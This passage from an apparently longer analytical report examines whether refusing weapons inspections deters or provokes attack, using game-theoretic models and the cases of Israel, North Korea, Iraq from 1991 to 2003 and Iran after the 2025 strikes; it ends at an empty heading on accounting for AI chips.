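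This also determines how often a normal B tries to arm. A leader with an *a* of exactly 0.4 has to find attacking and waiting equally good. The chance that B is both armed and crazy is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chance that it is both armed and normal is 0.5 × 0.9 × *x* = 0.45*x*, where *x* is how often a normal B tries. So

0.4 − 6(0.05 + 0.45*x*) = −10(0.05) − 1(0.45*x*)

The left side is what A expects from attacking, and the right side is what it expects from waiting. The solution is *x* ≈ 0.267, so a normal B tries to arm about 27% of the time, and overall B is armed 17% of the time. The doubt is credible because some of the governments that refuse inspection really are armed.

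Even without choosing at random, B can keep A unsure whether it has armed. If B's leader knows how expensive the weapons would be and A does not, he can arm whenever they are cheap enough.

### Fewer weapons and more attacks

The table compares the two equilibria, leaving out the small cost of inspections.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is armed | 50% | 17% |
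| Chance that A attacks | 29.5% | 46% |
| Chance that A attacks if B is armed | 9% | 46% |
| Chance that A attacks if B is unarmed | 50% | 46% |
| Payoff to a dove | −0.95 | −0.62 |
| Payoff to an opportunist with *a* = 0.4 | −0.75 | −0.62 |
| Payoff to a hawk with *a* = 4.5 | 1.50 | 3.48 |
| Payoff to a normal B | −4.71 | −4.60 |

Every type of A prefers ambiguity. Doves and hawks would ignore the inspectors' findings, since a dove never attacks and a hawk always does. They only want B to be unarmed, and ambiguity makes that more likely. An opportunist would use the findings, but the lower risk that B is armed is worth more to him. The smallest gain is 0.13, for the opportunist with an *a* of 0.4.

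A normal B prefers ambiguity too, but only by about 0.11. Doubt about whether B is armed deters only the mildest opportunists, with an *a* between 0 and 0.4, who make up 4% of A's possible leaders. Tougher opportunists, another 37%, attack despite the doubt, but would not if they could see B's weapons. A normal B can tolerate these mistaken attacks because its weapons make up for almost all the harm. A crazy B also enjoys possessing the weapons in peace, so it has more to lose from a mistaken attack and prefers ambiguity only if peaceful possession is worth less than about 0.58 to it.

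Refusing inspection deters attacks only on an unarmed B, whose risk falls from 50% to 46%. The risk to an armed B rises sharply, and the overall chance of an attack is much higher under ambiguity than under disclosure. Both leaders still prefer ambiguity, because B spends less on weapons and A more often attacks a country that cannot hit back. A neighbour that cared only about preventing war would choose disclosure, while one that feared the spread of weapons would choose ambiguity, because B would then end up armed and at peace about 9% of the time instead of 45.5%.

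### How the price of weapons changes the answer

Ambiguity helps A in this example only because the weapons are neither too expensive nor too cheap. Suppose B cannot hide its weapons, and A would assume that only a crazy leader has them. A would attack an armed B with 90% probability and an unarmed B with 50% probability, but an armed B would lose only 0.5 if attacked. Arming would therefore reduce B's expected loss from 5 to 0.45, so an attempt to arm with a 50% chance of success would be worth 2.275. If A were certain to attack, the same attempt would be worth 4.75. Dividing 2.275 by 4.75 gives a normalized cost of about 0.48.

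Above that level, a normal B would not buy weapons it could not hide, so inspection would be better for A. Ambiguity would only make A less certain and give B a chance to arm in secret. Baliga and Sjöström accept the conventional case for inspections in this situation.

When the normalized cost of weapons is below about 0.44, some opportunists begin to want inspections, because many normal leaders then buy weapons even under ambiguity. At a cost of 0.40, for example, a normal B tries to arm 53% of the time. An opportunist with an *a* of 1 expects −0.74 under ambiguity and −0.45 under disclosure, so he would rather know whether B is armed, even though B is more likely to be armed under disclosure.

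In this example, the result would change if the weapons programme cost only about 4% more or less than the one in the table. With other numbers, the result would hold over a wider or narrower range. But nobody could measure a foreign government's costs and fears precisely enough to know whether it fell within that range, so the model is a weak basis for advising a government to stop asking for inspections. It is more useful as a warning that inspections can give a government a reason to arm.

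### Inspections on demand

When the types of A disagree about inspections, A's message at the start becomes useful. In Baliga and Sjöström's mixed inspections equilibrium, A sends either a conciliatory message or a tough one, which works as a demand for inspections. After a tough message, B always tries to arm and lets inspectors in if it succeeds. After a conciliatory message, B tries to arm less often and keeps inspectors out.

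At a normalized cost of 0.40, leaders with an *a* between about 0.46 and 1.36 send the tough message, which demands inspections. They are the opportunists who are least sure what to do, and they make up 9% of A's possible leaders. All the others send the conciliatory message. The leaders who demand inspections accept that doing so raises the chance that B is armed from about 27% to 50%, because they can then avoid attacking B if it has weapons.

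Hawks also send the conciliatory message, because they hope to find B unarmed when they attack. B knows this, so it trusts the message only if doves are common enough. The equilibrium requires hawks' share of all hawks and doves to be smaller than the normalized cost. Here that share is about 15%, well below the normalized cost of 40%. If A were much more likely to be a hawk, B would arm whatever A said.

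No type of A does worse in this equilibrium than under full disclosure, because any type could send the tough message and get the same result as under disclosure. B, however, may do worse. At a normalized cost of 0.40, full disclosure and full ambiguity are also possible. The model does not determine which of the three patterns two governments would follow, because that depends on what each expects of the other.

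### What the result needs

Ambiguity can help A because A cannot credibly promise to leave an unarmed B alone. If opportunists could bind themselves to that promise, a B that had proved it was unarmed would have only the hawks to fear. The hawks' 9% is far below the 46% at which arming becomes worthwhile, so B would stay unarmed and could safely let inspectors in. By not asking for inspections, A gets some of the benefit of such a promise. A credible security guarantee would work better and avoid the mistaken attacks.

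The assumption of perfect inspectors matters because, with them, a government must either reveal whether it has weapons or refuse inspection. Real inspectors cannot rule out undeclared sites, so a government could let them in and still leave some doubt. An unarmed government might therefore cooperate and keep a little of the protection that doubt provides, while an armed one might not be believed if it denied having weapons.

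Ambiguity also depends on B gaining nothing important from being known to have weapons. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that it would break down if such benefits were large. A government that wants prestige at home or abroad, for example, has a reason to display its weapons. India tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998.

Benson and Wen doubt that ambiguity is often the better arrangement. By their count, 190 countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 2012, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside it. The major powers consistently press others to join, which would be odd if they usually benefited from ambiguity.

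In this model, besides attacking or doing nothing, A can offer B something in return for disarming, such as money, civilian nuclear technology or a security assurance. In one version A can see whether B has armed, and in the other it cannot. Deterrence by doubt is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and inspections are more likely to bring peace without new weapons. A is also more willing to make an offer when it can check whether B has disarmed.

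The membership figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most countries that joined the treaty did not face a powerful enemy that might attack if it learned they were unarmed. Many also could not have afforded a weapons programme, and Baliga and Sjöström's model implies that inspections are better in their case too. The possibility of payments is a stronger objection, because a government that would accept aid or a guarantee has less need to protect itself by keeping enemies unsure whether it is armed.

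### Uncertainty as a cause of war

Refusing inspection can provoke an attack, rather than deter one as in Baliga and Sjöström's example, if a rival fears what B might become. The refusal discussed earlier raised the estimate that the government was armed, or arming, from 30% to 56%. Suppose its rival has no interest in exploiting weakness and only wants to stop a dangerous programme. The rival would lose 4 from a preventive war and 10 if the programme succeeded, so it would attack if it thought the chance of a programme was above 40%. The refusal that protected the government from an opportunist would therefore lead this rival to attack.

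*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) makes the general version of this argument. It argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make, and examines how the outcome depends on whether rivals can see them. If the investment is perfectly visible, a rival can threaten to attack before it makes the government stronger. The government then has no reason to start investing, and neither side has to fight.

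If a government can hide its investment in a weapon, it may hope to surprise its rivals with the finished weapon. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is arming. On this view, inspection prevents war by letting a government show that it has not started to arm.

The two theories differ over why A would attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunistic A attacks because B is weak, so proof of B's weakness is dangerous. In Debs and Monteiro's, A attacks to prevent B from becoming strong, so proof that B is not arming removes the reason for war. The timing of inspections also matters, because a weapons programme cannot deter an attack until it produces a weapon, and a rival that can see the programme can threaten to destroy it before then. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors come only after B's attempt to arm has succeeded or failed.

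Neither theory is right for every pair of governments. B would have to judge whether its enemy was greedy or frightened, and an enemy has good reasons to appear frightened. The same enemy may also want to exploit B's weakness in one dispute and fear B's strength in another.

Two states' fears can also reinforce each other. Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, describe a "nuclear security dilemma" in which B arms because it expects an attack, and A attacks because it expects B to be armed and dangerous. Even a government that otherwise doesn't want nuclear weapons would arm in this situation, because it would be better off with them in the war it expects. A would leave B alone if it were sure that B's leader was normal.

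In this model, B has another reason to be ambiguous, because A may pay it to disarm. B cannot arm every time and wait for an offer. If A were sure to pay, B could save the cost of the weapons and collect the money unarmed, and A would then have nothing to pay for. Payments therefore make sense only when A is uncertain whether B is armed.

A programme that takes years gives rivals more chances to make a mistake. In Bas and Coe's model (*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, 2016), a rival gets imperfect information about a nuclear programme over time and waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. The rival may wait too long, or attack a programme that was further from a weapon than it thought. Bas and Coe report that historical cases fit this pattern, and that most such encounters followed the programme's progress and what intelligence agencies believed about it.

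They also find that better monitoring can encourage a government to seek nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that a rival can hold off attacking if it trusts its monitoring to warn it in time, and a government that expects this delay has more time to work on a weapon. Inspections that reduce the risk of a mistaken war might therefore make it safer to begin a weapons programme, though not necessarily to finish one.

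### Israel and North Korea

Israel has long refused to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons. Baliga and Sjöström quote the journalist Myre, who said in 2006 that this ambiguity may be "a way of creating a deterrent, without making it explicit". He added that an open declaration might invite sanctions or encourage an arms race in the Middle East.

Israel's undisclosed possession of nuclear weapons is an imperfect example of deterrence by doubt. Other governments generally assume that Israel has these weapons, so a potential attacker has little reason to hope that it doesn't, even though Israel refuses to say. The policy seems better suited to avoiding the diplomatic problems that open possession would cause. Baliga and Sjöström's model includes one such problem, that a rival may see the weapons as a sign of dangerous intentions and attack, but it leaves out sanctions and an arms race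 among neighbours.

North Korea expelled the IAEA's monitors in December 2002 and then said that it had extracted plutonium from 8,000 used fuel rods for its "deterrent". In January 2004 it went further and showed part of its programme to a group of Americans at Yongbyon. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, they were the first foreigners it had let into its key nuclear facilities since the expulsion.

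One of them was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker (2004), in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, told the committee that his hosts had shown him a running reactor and a storage pool with no fuel rods left in it. To remove any doubt, the staff let him choose a closed canister at random and open it, and it was empty.

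The staff also brought him a glass jar that they said contained 200 grams of plutonium metal. It felt heavy and slightly warm, though the building was unheated, and a radiation detector registered a count near the box that held it. He thought this was consistent with plutonium but could not confirm it with such simple tools. He also could not tell when the metal had been made. The centre's director told him, correctly, that finding out would require the americium test described earlier.

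Kim Gye Gwan, a vice foreign minister, told the visitors that their hosts wanted transparency. But he worried that if they reported that his country was already armed, the news "may cause the U.S. to act against us". In another conversation, he asked whether the U.S. might use Hecker's conclusions as a pretext for an attack.

Baliga and Sjöström cite Kim's first remark to show that North Korea valued ambiguity as protection against sanctions. Hecker's fuller account suggests a more complicated motive. He thought North Korea had invited the group because it feared the United States did not believe its claims about plutonium. In his view, North Korea wanted Americans to take its programme seriously, but not to think the programme was so advanced that they had to act.

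The hosts left open the most important question, which was whether North Korea had a nuclear deterrent. Hecker explained that a deterrent would require plutonium metal, a working bomb design and a way to deliver the bomb. He had seen evidence only of the first, and when he asked to meet people who could discuss the others, officials told him there was not enough time to arrange it. Yet according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, Kim claimed in a discussion after the visit that North Korea, unlike Iran and Libya, had weapons of mass destruction.

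Baliga and Sjöström's model doesn't allow for this kind of partial disclosure, because its inspections reveal either everything or nothing. In discussing possible extensions, Baliga and Sjöström suggest a better description, in which a weapons programme has several steps and a government can leave others unsure how many it has completed. The government may be most vulnerable when it has completed only some of the steps, since its rivals then have a reason to attack and less to fear if they do.

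Hecker thought some of the ambiguity might be deliberate, but he told his hosts that ambiguity often leads to miscalculation, which could be disastrous with nuclear weapons. His hosts had hoped he would reach firmer conclusions. In October 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear device.

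## Refusal in practice: Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Iran since 2025

North Korea wanted foreigners to take seriously the weapons it was still developing. Iraq, more strangely, gave up its banned weapons in the early 1990s but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. Iran has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025.

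The evidence on Iraq is much better than the evidence on Iran. American forces captured recordings of President Saddam Hussein's private meetings, so historians can compare what he said in public with what he told his advisers. For Iran, outsiders have only official statements, satellite pictures and the IAEA's reports.

### What inspectors missed before 1991

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, were under IAEA safeguards. In June 1981 Israel bombed the largest of them, Osirak. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025), a history that draws on the captured recordings, describes Saddam's response. He put more money into the nuclear programme, planned to bury future plants, and told his scientists to avoid foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies.

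Iraq could not make plutonium or build large numbers of centrifuges without foreign equipment. It made the most progress with an older method that uses magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones, which it first got to work in January 1986. By 1987 a special group was working on a bomb at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors were visiting. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ordered the scientists to build a bomb within six months. They planned to use highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking twice a year.

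The inspectors missed all this because they looked only at what Iraq had declared. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Foreign intelligence agencies did little better. Israeli intelligence first heard about the secret enrichment programme in 1989, and the United States learned how large it was only after driving Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. Two historians of the programme, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, believe Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

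### What inspectors found and destroyed

In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and made the IAEA responsible for inspecting the nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association notes that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the end of economic sanctions to disarmament. Iraq had imported 70% of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war, so it had a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors.

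By its own count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a factory where Iraq had made biological agents. The IAEA dismantled the nuclear programme and had removed the last weapon-usable uranium by early 1994.

Iraq also destroyed many weapons itself in the summer of 1991, in secret and without keeping full records. South Africa had destroyed most of its records, but it then cooperated with inspectors. Iraq at first denied that many of the weapons had ever existed. When it later admitted they had, it could not prove it had destroyed them all.

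In 2002 Americans disagreed about how well the inspections had worked. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said at a panel the association published as *Disarming Iraq* that inspectors had removed most of Iraq's banned capabilities even without the country's full cooperation. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* argued that Iraq had weakened the inspections by renegotiating their terms and had made a charade of its obligations. Both were partly right, since inspectors can destroy a great deal without being able to tell how much is left.

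### What Iraq obstructed

Iraq began obstructing inspectors almost at once. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi forces held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team refused to hand over documents it had found about the nuclear programme.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamil defected to Jordan. Iraq feared that he would reveal what it had hidden, so it admitted to the six-month bomb project and to putting biological agents into weapons. It also led inspectors to a farm with hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and blamed Kamil for hiding them.

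UNSCOM had caught Iraq in so many lies that it began to investigate the concealment itself. It suspected the organisations that Saddam trusted most, including the Special Republican Guard and the intelligence services, and it wanted to enter their buildings and his palaces. Iraq delayed or refused many of these visits and stopped cooperating in 1998. The inspectors left that December, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days.

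Inspectors did not return until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. This time they had wide access. They destroyed dozens of missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They left in March 2003, days before the invasion.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the occupied country. Its final report, presented in 2004 by its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. The group found no evidence of work on biological weapons for military purposes after 1996. It also judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan to do so.

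### Deterrence by doubt

Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam still feared it. Duelfer's group thought he had two incompatible aims, to convince the Security Council that he had disarmed and to leave Iran thinking that he might not have.

A 2006 study for the US military by Kevin Woods and colleagues drew on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials. One official, Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, recalled a meeting at which Saddam told senior colleagues that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. When someone suggested removing all doubt about this, Saddam refused because he thought it might encourage Israel to attack.

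*Beware of Dog*, an essay in a Yale student journal, uses the FBI's interrogations of Saddam to argue that he was bluffing to deter Iran and other enemies by claiming to have weapons he did not have. But his government officially denied having any, including in a declaration of about 12,000 pages that it sent to the UN in December 2002.

One of Saddam's statements to the FBI also supports a different explanation, the transparency–security trade-off. He said in June 2004 that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do Iraq the most damage. A government can fear this whether or not anyone believes it has forbidden weapons.

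These accounts also share a weakness. Saddam and al-Majid gave them as prisoners, after their government had fallen, and a defeated leader may rather claim he was bluffing than admit a mistake. Pauly looked for the same reasoning in records from Saddam's time in power and reports "no new evidence" for it.

### Protecting the regime

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. The inspections were therefore never thorough enough to reassure other governments, which contributed to the war in 2003.

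The fear was reasonable. In 1996 Iraq broke up a coup plot that the CIA had supported. In October 1998 the US Congress passed a law that made removing Saddam official American policy. The bombing that December hit the headquarters and barracks of his security forces as well as suspected weapons sites. A few weeks later, American officials acknowledged that spies had worked on UNSCOM's teams. Saddam relied on secrecy about his movements and guards to stay alive. Pauly notes that even a list of former weapons factories was much like a list of targets for air strikes.

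This explanation fits the late 1990s best, and Pauly finds support for it in Iraqi records from then on, especially after 1998. It explains less well why Iraq hid its nuclear and biological programmes in 1991, when inspectors were asking about laboratories and factories and had not yet tried to enter the palaces.

### The cheater's dilemma

The third explanation starts with Iraq's lies in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders could not decide how much to reveal, because admitting more would make other governments less likely to lift sanctions, but denying everything would also keep the sanctions in place.

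Documents on the early years show that in spring 1991 Kamil told Jafar Jafar, the scientist who was preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration, to leave out any activity the inspectors did not already know about. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. In a later assessment, which Pauly quotes, the CIA concluded that Iraq had destroyed evidence so that its false claim to have no programmes would become true "in a legalistic sense".

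Saddam expected the inspections to be short. By August 1991 he was already complaining to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and got nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread."

Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam could not fully control his own officials. They had spent years hiding things on his orders, and he was dangerous and unpredictable. When he told them to cooperate, they could not be sure he meant it, and a disclosure he had authorised might still anger him. Their fear also made later honesty less convincing, because inspectors could not tell whether a frightened official with missing papers was hiding a weapon or protecting himself.

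Pauly accepts most of this but thinks it blames Iraq too much. In his view, the United States never convinced Saddam that cooperation would be rewarded. He divides the years from 1991 to 2003 into seven periods and rates the threats against Iraq as highly credible in all of them. Iraq made concessions in four of the periods and refused in three, so doubts about the threats cannot explain the difference. He rates the promise of relief as medium or high in three of the four periods when Iraq made concessions, and as low or worse in all three when it refused. The exception is 2002, when Saddam let inspectors back in without much hope of relief, though by then he had no weapons programme left to give up.

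This is a good match, but Pauly had to infer how credible the promises seemed from records he also used to explain Iraq's choices. Someone who read the same conversations with another theory in mind might have rated the promises differently.

### Which evidence separates them

All three explanations predict that Iraq would obstruct inspectors, but they differ on where it would do so and what its leaders would say to each other.

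| Explanation | Where obstruction should be worst | What Saddam should say in private |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by doubt | Wherever inspectors could confirm that no weapons remained | Iran or Israel must stay unsure |
| Protecting the regime | Palaces and security services | Inspectors are spying or helping a coup |
| Cheater's dilemma | Wherever records or staff could reveal past cheating | New admissions will bring more punishment |

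The timing of Iraq's admissions supports the cheater's dilemma. In August 1995, Kamil was about to tell Iraq's opponents what it had hidden, so a leader trying to admit only what they already knew had to confess then. Wanting to keep Iran unsure about his weapons would have given him no particular reason to do so.

Saddam's fear of a coup explains the disputes over access to palaces and security offices from 1996 onwards better than the cheater's dilemma does. But the dilemma could also explain some of them, because the organisations that guarded Saddam had helped to hide the weapons and might still have held incriminating papers.

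The private records suggest that deterrence by doubt was not Saddam's main motive, but they are not conclusive because they cover only some of his meetings. He could also have valued the doubt as a side benefit of secrecy that he wanted for other reasons. His decision to readmit inspectors in 2002 also counts against this explanation, because they threatened to remove the doubt, though by then he probably feared an American invasion more than an Iranian one.

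Iraq's motives for resisting inspections seem to have changed. In the early 1990s it mainly wanted to hide past cheating. Later it increasingly wanted to protect the regime, and it lost hope that sanctions would end. By the time it readmitted inspectors in 2002, its record made an honest denial look much like the earlier false ones. According to Braut-Hegghammer, officials were still arguing about what to disclose and what to deny.

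### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

Iran's dispute with the IAEA is also partly about its past nuclear activity. The agency spent years investigating traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025, its board found that Iran's failure to cooperate with this investigation broke its safeguards agreement. According to Libnanews (2026), Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the visit never took place.

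The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, gives the official sequence of events. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June 2025, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. So the bombing stopped the inspections, and Iran then kept them from resuming.

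Until then, inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost every day. But they had not seen Iran's centrifuge production workshops since February 2021, when Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The agency could check Iran's declared uranium much better than it could look for undeclared plants.

The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency counts as a significant quantity. Iran would still need to enrich it to about 90% for a typical weapon. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium in the same chemical form.

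The agency has lost continuity of knowledge and no longer knows where any of this is. Reuters reports, in the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site. Even if this is right, up to 240 kg is unaccounted for.

If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kg, they will have to work out whether the bombs destroyed the rest or someone removed it. About 42 kg of the 60% uranium, less than a tenth of the stock, contains one significant quantity. The agency's 2001 goals called for inspectors to detect the loss of that much highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 they had gone 17 months without being able to check.

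### From the Cairo agreement to a second war

On 9 September 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Inspectors then visited several undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant and the Tehran Research Reactor, but none of the bombed ones. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report, European governments prompted the UN to restore its sanctions later in September, complaining that Iran had not resumed full cooperation, clarified the state of its stockpile or entered direct talks with the United States. In response, Iran stopped implementing the Cairo agreement, and it formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board asked for a full account of the uranium.

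In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to check the material. Iran replied that the complex had been illegally attacked, and gave no access. Iran had already written that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations".

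The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, while the United States and Iran were holding indirect talks. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and damaged more nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting ended in April. On 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum outlining a peace deal. It provided for Iran to deal with its enriched uranium under a final agreement, for instance by diluting it in place under IAEA supervision.

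A week later, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead and that he was working out the details, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran understood the memorandum differently and intended to keep the key sites closed until there was a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over.

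### The referral and the November report

On 9 September the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. Since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

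Iran's failure to explain the old uranium traces was the breach that led to the referral. The dispute over the bombed sites came later, although the board has also demanded access to them. The agency has found Iran in breach of its obligations, but it has not found that Iran took uranium from the declared stock to make a weapon.

Grossi's report of 13 November keeps this distinction. According to passages quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency would need evidence that material had left peaceful use to find diversion, and would need to measure the material or have an unbroken record of where it has been to rule diversion out. At present it can do neither. Even *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak,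 makes this point in its introduction. Iran's critics could add that the agency lacks the evidence because Iran won't let it look.

Inspectors visited Bushehr in June, September and October 2026 and checked its stock of nuclear material. They have had no access to any other declared facility since the second war began in February, although the agency repeatedly notified Iran of planned inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor and a set of laboratories in the same city.

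### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors would stay out until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's conditions. He said the request to see the damaged sites was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry" (AFP, *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites*, 2026).

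An inspector's report could help an attacker plan further strikes. A satellite can photograph a hole in a mountain, but someone would have to go inside to learn whether the bomb had reached the centrifuges. If it had not, the attacker would know to strike again, perhaps with a different weapon. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, published by Savage Minds, a newsletter sympathetic to Tehran's case, reports that Iran regards wartime inspections as a way to gather intelligence for further attacks, and that it has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Iran has not published proof of the accusation.

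Recent events have made Iranian officials more suspicious. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report, notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Israel attacked the day after the board's decision of June 2025, and the second war began the day after a report by Grossi. Attacks on this scale take a long time to prepare, so the findings probably did not cause them, but the findings may have helped the attackers justify them. In November 2026 the United States offered 20 million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

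The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject Iran's reasons. At the board's meeting on 19 November, they pressed Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Their resolution in September had called for talks without preconditions. Grossi holds that a safeguards agreement legally stays in force whatever the circumstances. But he accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and has offered to proceed in small steps, possibly by revising the Cairo agreement.

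On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, added another condition. He said the agency could not demand inspections of sites under attack or threat while it refused to condemn the strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but this evidently does not satisfy Iran. Underground plants are both protected and hidden, but Eslami also denied that Iran had built them to conceal its work and said it had built them for protection, according to JNS's *Iran*.

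### What the theories predict

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits Iran's stated reasons well. A government at war has more to lose if its enemy learns about its sites, so we would expect it to restrict access most where the information would help an attacker. Bushehr is a power station whose location everybody knows, and inspectors who count its fuel learn little of military value. Inspections of the tunnels at Isfahan could reveal more that would help an attacker.

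But a government hiding uranium for a bomb would also open the power station and close the tunnels, because the weapon-usable material was in the tunnels. One way to tell the two cases apart is to offer an inspection that reveals less. In February 2026 the agency proposed to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, if Iran preferred not to allow a visit to the site. Iran has still not provided the design information. This weakens the argument about bomb damage, since an office meeting would not reveal the damage. Iran could still be withholding the information for fear of attack, because the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, and its location would be valuable to an attacker.

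Fear of damage assessment also doesn't easily explain why Iran has closed the Tehran reactor and laboratories to inspectors. The agency confirmed that the June 2025 strikes had not affected them, and Iran let inspectors visit the reactor that autumn. Iran's demands for unfrozen assets and an end to sanctions suggest that it may now be withholding access as a bargaining tool. It may instead be unwilling to have foreign inspectors in the capital during a war.

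Pauly's argument about Iraq also applies to Iran. Iran allowed some inspections in September 2025, and the UN restored sanctions that month. Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026, and Trump abandoned it three weeks later. In November he suggested that he did not need a deal. Iranian leaders could easily conclude, as Saddam did in 1991, that concessions would not reduce the harm. Western governments would answer that the concessions were too small, because Iran never opened the sites that mattered.

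Deterrence by doubt fits Iran less well. Iran denies that it wants a bomb, and its officials do not hint in these statements that it might have one. They may still see an advantage in leaving their enemies unsure where the uranium is. But the United States and Israel say they are fighting to stop Iran from becoming a nuclear power. That makes them more like the frightened rival in Debs and Monteiro's theory than the opportunist who attacks a weak country, and doubt about missing uranium gives a frightened rival a reason to attack.

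### What the cases cannot show

We can't tell from the order of events in Iran whether access or refusal is safer. Israel attacked in June 2025 while inspectors were working in the country, and the second attack came after Iran had kept them out of the bombed sites for eight months. Neither access nor refusal prevented an attack, but the first might have come sooner without inspectors, and the second might have come even if Iran had let them in.

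Attacks that did not happen are equally hard to learn from. Neither Iran nor Israel invaded Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Deterrence by doubt could be the reason, but Iran was also recovering from eight years of war, American aircraft were patrolling much of Iraq, and neither country had an obvious reason to invade. If nobody bombs the Isfahan tunnels again, the United States and Israel may have held back because they do not know what is inside, because they think the tunnels are too deep, or because they fear what Iran would do to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

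The captured recordings are evidence of what Saddam wanted his enemies to believe. Even for Iraq, they don't show whether doubt deterred anyone. That depended on what leaders in Tehran and Jerusalem believed and had been planning to do, and historians would need records of those leaders' meetings to find out.

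## Accounting for AI chips and training runs

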